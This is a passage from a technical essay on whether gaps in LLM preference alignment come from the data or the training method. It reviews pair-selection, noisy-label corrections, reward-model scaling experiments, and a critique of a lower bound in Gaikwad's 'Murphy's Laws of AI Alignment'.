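A developer can also get more from each label by choosing pairs carefully. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, propose generating many answers to each prompt, which is cheap, and paying people to compare only the most informative pairs. When scores are weighted sums of features, a label gives the most information about the weights if the two answers differ a lot and the rater's choice is hard to predict. Han and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO-trained model falls short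 of the best one, and both bounds depend on which pairs the developer labels. Their selection method needed fewer labels than common alternatives in tests on film reviews and HH.

The proof assumes that people's choices fit a Bradley–Terry model. If they don't, changing which pairs people compare can also change which answer ranks first, even with unlimited data, because the standard loss ranks answers by Borda score. A selection of pairs that reduces sampling error could then increase method error.

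Generalising across prompts can also lead a model to contradict the majority's preference. Suppose the majority prefers the hedged answer on 200 of the 1,000 prompts, again by 60–40. The direct answer still gets 56% of all labels. A model that can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart will score the direct answer higher on all 1,000, including those 200, however many labels it has. More labels help only if something in the text distinguishes the two kinds.

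### When no number of queries is enough

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to calculate how many comparisons a developer needs to overcome biased feedback. Gaikwad assumes that labels lean systematically one way on a share α of "hard" prompts and are equally likely to go either way on all others. The second assumption is odd because raters usually agree on easy prompts, but the argument depends only on the hard ones.

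The next step of the argument involves two possible worlds, "plus" and "minus", that differ only in which answer is better on the hard prompts. The developer doesn't know which world is real, and training for the wrong one lowers the average benefit by γ. A label on a hard prompt favours the better answer with probability ½ + ε in the plus world and ½ − ε in the minus world.

From this, Gaikwad derives a minimum for the worst-case loss after $n$ queries:

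$$\text{loss} \ge \frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon).$$

Here κ is supposed to measure how much one label on a hard prompt helps tell the worlds apart. The bound falls towards zero as $n$ grows, which suggests enough queries could solve the problem.

But the two worlds produce identical labels. Let ε be 0.1, and let A be the better answer in the plus world and B in the minus world. In the plus world, 60% of labels favour A. In the minus world, 40% favour B, so 60% again favour A. A label therefore gives no information about which world is real, and κ should be replaced with zero. In the worst case, the developer can do no better than toss a coin between A and B, which loses γ/2 on average after any number of queries. Gaikwad's bound still holds, because γ/2 exceeds it, but it greatly understates the loss.

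The proposed remedy is an oracle that flags the hard prompts, so that the developer can collect labels only on those and follow the majority. Gaikwad's proof requires the majority to favour different answers in the two worlds, but the majority favours A in both. The oracle doesn't help because it identifies where the labels are biased, but not whether they favour the right answer.

The mathematics works under a different reading of the set-up, in which labels favour the better answer with probability ½ + ε in both worlds. The two worlds then produce different labels, and the oracle is useful. With α at 5% and ε at 0.1, a developer would need about 230 labels on flagged prompts, found among some 4,600 prompts, to reduce the expected loss to 1% of γ. But because the labels are only noisy under this reading, a developer without the oracle could also succeed by collecting enough of them, so this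 version doesn't support the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins". Gaikwad specifies simulations but reports no results from them.

A different kind of data would distinguish the original worlds. The labels there are either mostly right on all hard prompts or mostly wrong on all of them, so one judgement that the developer knows to be correct would show which is the case. Gaikwad mentions "adjudicated comparisons" as a way to measure the bias, and these could provide such a judgement. Another suggestion is to flag prompts on which two preference models disagree, but that would miss any bias that all raters share, since both models would learn it.

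### Experiments with more and cleaner data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) directly measured the benefit of more comparisons in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. Each small model then rated up to 8,192 answers to a new prompt, and the large model scored the top-rated answer.

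A small model's best score rose roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On that curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000. Improving as much again as from 10,000 to 300,000 would take about 15 million comparisons in total. For the smallest model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse. The pattern was similar when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels.

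Returns diminish here even though a single simulated judge made every choice. Aouad and colleagues explain that exceptional answers are rare, so a developer has to compare many more answers to find a slightly better one. They also calculate that the distance a model can safely move from its reference model grows with $\log M$, so more data lets a developer use a weaker penalty on that distance. The judge's choices vary only through random noise, so the experiment isolates sampling error from conflict between people.

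Random errors do limited damage in other tests too. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 84.3% on RewardBench when trained on clean labels and 75.7% when half of the labels were random, so it kept about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

If a developer knows the rate ε at which labels flip at random, a corrected loss can also restore the size of the majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for DPO:

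$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With a 20% error rate, this correction turns a recorded 56–44 split back into 60–40. But *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that error rates vary, with more errors on ambiguous prompts. The correction can also make the estimate worse when errors favour one response. In the earlier length example, 55% of raters preferred A but only 46% of labels favoured it, with 13% of labels wrong. Correcting for a uniform 13% error rate would lower A's share to about 45%.

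The largest improvements came from changing how people label. The team behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that 12 million additional public comparisons, used as they were, didn't improve on their starting model. Carefully checked comparisons kept helping, and 290,000 of them were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion. In a separate test, the team compared three ways of using human labour:

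| What the human raters had | Gain in average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 points |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict checking procedure | 3.2 points |

A rater who looks up a claim can prefer a different answer from one who only reads it, so these gains support collecting a different kind of data rather than more of the same kind. The gains were also measured on benchmarks whose questions often have a correct answer, so they don't show that raters with these tools would better represent users' tastes.

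*RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that a reward model classified as wrong, which were 25% of the labels in HH and 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Models trained with DPO on the changed datasets improved more than those trained on the originals. The reward model may have used similar comparisons to reverse individual labels that recorded a mistake or a minority view. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two, which a developer would need to do to preserve minority views.

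Using several raters per pair has made less difference so far. In a study of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models either on majority verdicts or on every label separately. Training on majority verdicts gave 66.3% accuracy on MultiPref and 68.3% on HelpSteer2, compared with 64.8% and 67.8% for training on separate labels. With 500 test pairs in each dataset, these differences could be due to chance.

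Accuracy at predicting individual labels has a ceiling, since even a perfect model can predict only 60% of labels on a pair that splits 60–40. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. At that rate, someone who always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual rater between 73% and 84% of the time. The low end applies if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and the high end if every pair splits 84–16. InstructGPT's reward models reached 72.4%, which could be close to the ceiling or well below it. Collecting repeated labels on the same pairs would show where the ceiling is.

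Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested the effect of scale on a different population, the users of Stack Exchange. They trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from this group of question-and-answer forums, using votes as preferences. More data steadily improved the models' ability to spot flawed answers, and the largest model also got better at recognising correct ones. On tests of subjective preference, including real choices from Chatbot Arena, the models soon stopped improving or got worse.

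Style was part of the reason, because the models relied less on length as training continued, while some of the test judges favoured longer answers. But correcting for style didn't make more forum data useful on these tests. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters and the test judges want different things, which would be a collection bias.

Their later experiments fit this explanation. A 72-billion-parameter model that they tuned on 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 correctly predicted 64.8% of Chatbot Arena choices, and training it on the forum data first raised that to 66.7%. Tuning on 800,000 pairs from a collection of preference data gave 68.1% without any forum data.

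### Causes and remedies

| Cause of the gap | More of the same data | Different data | A different method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few labels, or random errors | Repairs it | Informative pairs reduce the number of labels needed | Correcting for a known error rate restores the size of a lead |
| Raters unlike users | No effect | Representative raters | Reweighting, if the data record each rater's group |
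| Biases that raters share | No effect | Judgements from people who check the answers | Helps only with biases that the developer can identify and measure |
| Answers that raters never see | No effect | More varied answers | No effect |
| Missing circumstances | No effect | A record of the user's purpose or situation | Predicting a spread of scores detects some cases |
| Averaging over three or more answers | No effect | A different mix of answers can help | Majority verdicts, a 0–1 loss or NLHF |
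| Majority cycles | No effect | A new answer might beat all the others | A random mix is fair but has no majority behind it |
| Unknown strength of preference, which matters for average benefit | No effect if choices are single and anonymous | Repeated choices, ratings or response times | Works only under strong assumptions |
| Pull of the reference model | Makes a weaker penalty safer | No direct effect | A smaller penalty weight |

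### A data problem or a method problem

The best argument for concentrating on data is that no voting rule can recover preferences missing from the labels. Better data has also brought large gains without a change of method. The main *Skywork-Reward-V2* model, which uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, predicted 77.3% of choices on a test of real human preferences, compared with 64.2% for the best earlier open models. Part of that gain depended on the base model, since a model of the same size built on a different base reached only 70.6% with the same data. The team also found that several modified-loss variants of an older reward model did worse on average than the original.

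Those who blame the method can reply that such tests average accuracy over pairs of answers, so they don't show whether the majority's favourite comes first among several. In cases like the colour example, cleaner data only makes the wrong ranking more certain. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) adds that data requirements jump when the assumed preference model is wrong.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) claim more broadly in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* that even 100 times more data won't bring proportional gains in both fairness and robustness. They argue that the computation needed to represent a global population while withstanding every kind of disturbance grows exponentially with the number of context dimensions. Following a majority is a much easier goal. About 9,600 randomly chosen people are enough to measure opinion on one pair of responses to within a percentage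 point, whether the population is a million or a billion. Sahoo and colleagues also say current datasets contain 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, far fewer than the 169,352 in HH.

Experiments currently support the case for better data more than the case against the method, which rests on proofs that hold under stated conditions. Nobody seems to have measured how often those conditions change which real answer wins. For prompts with two main answers, or one that nearly everyone prefers, improving the data is more useful than changing the method. For contested prompts with several plausible answers, a developer may need to do both.

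A developer could afford to test this directly by asking a representative sample of 65 users to rank the same four answers to each of 300 contested prompts. It could then fit one reward model with the standard loss and another with a majority-based loss, and count how often each model ranks the Condorcet winner first. The rankings would contain 117,000 pairwise comparisons, about half as many as the Community Alignment dataset.
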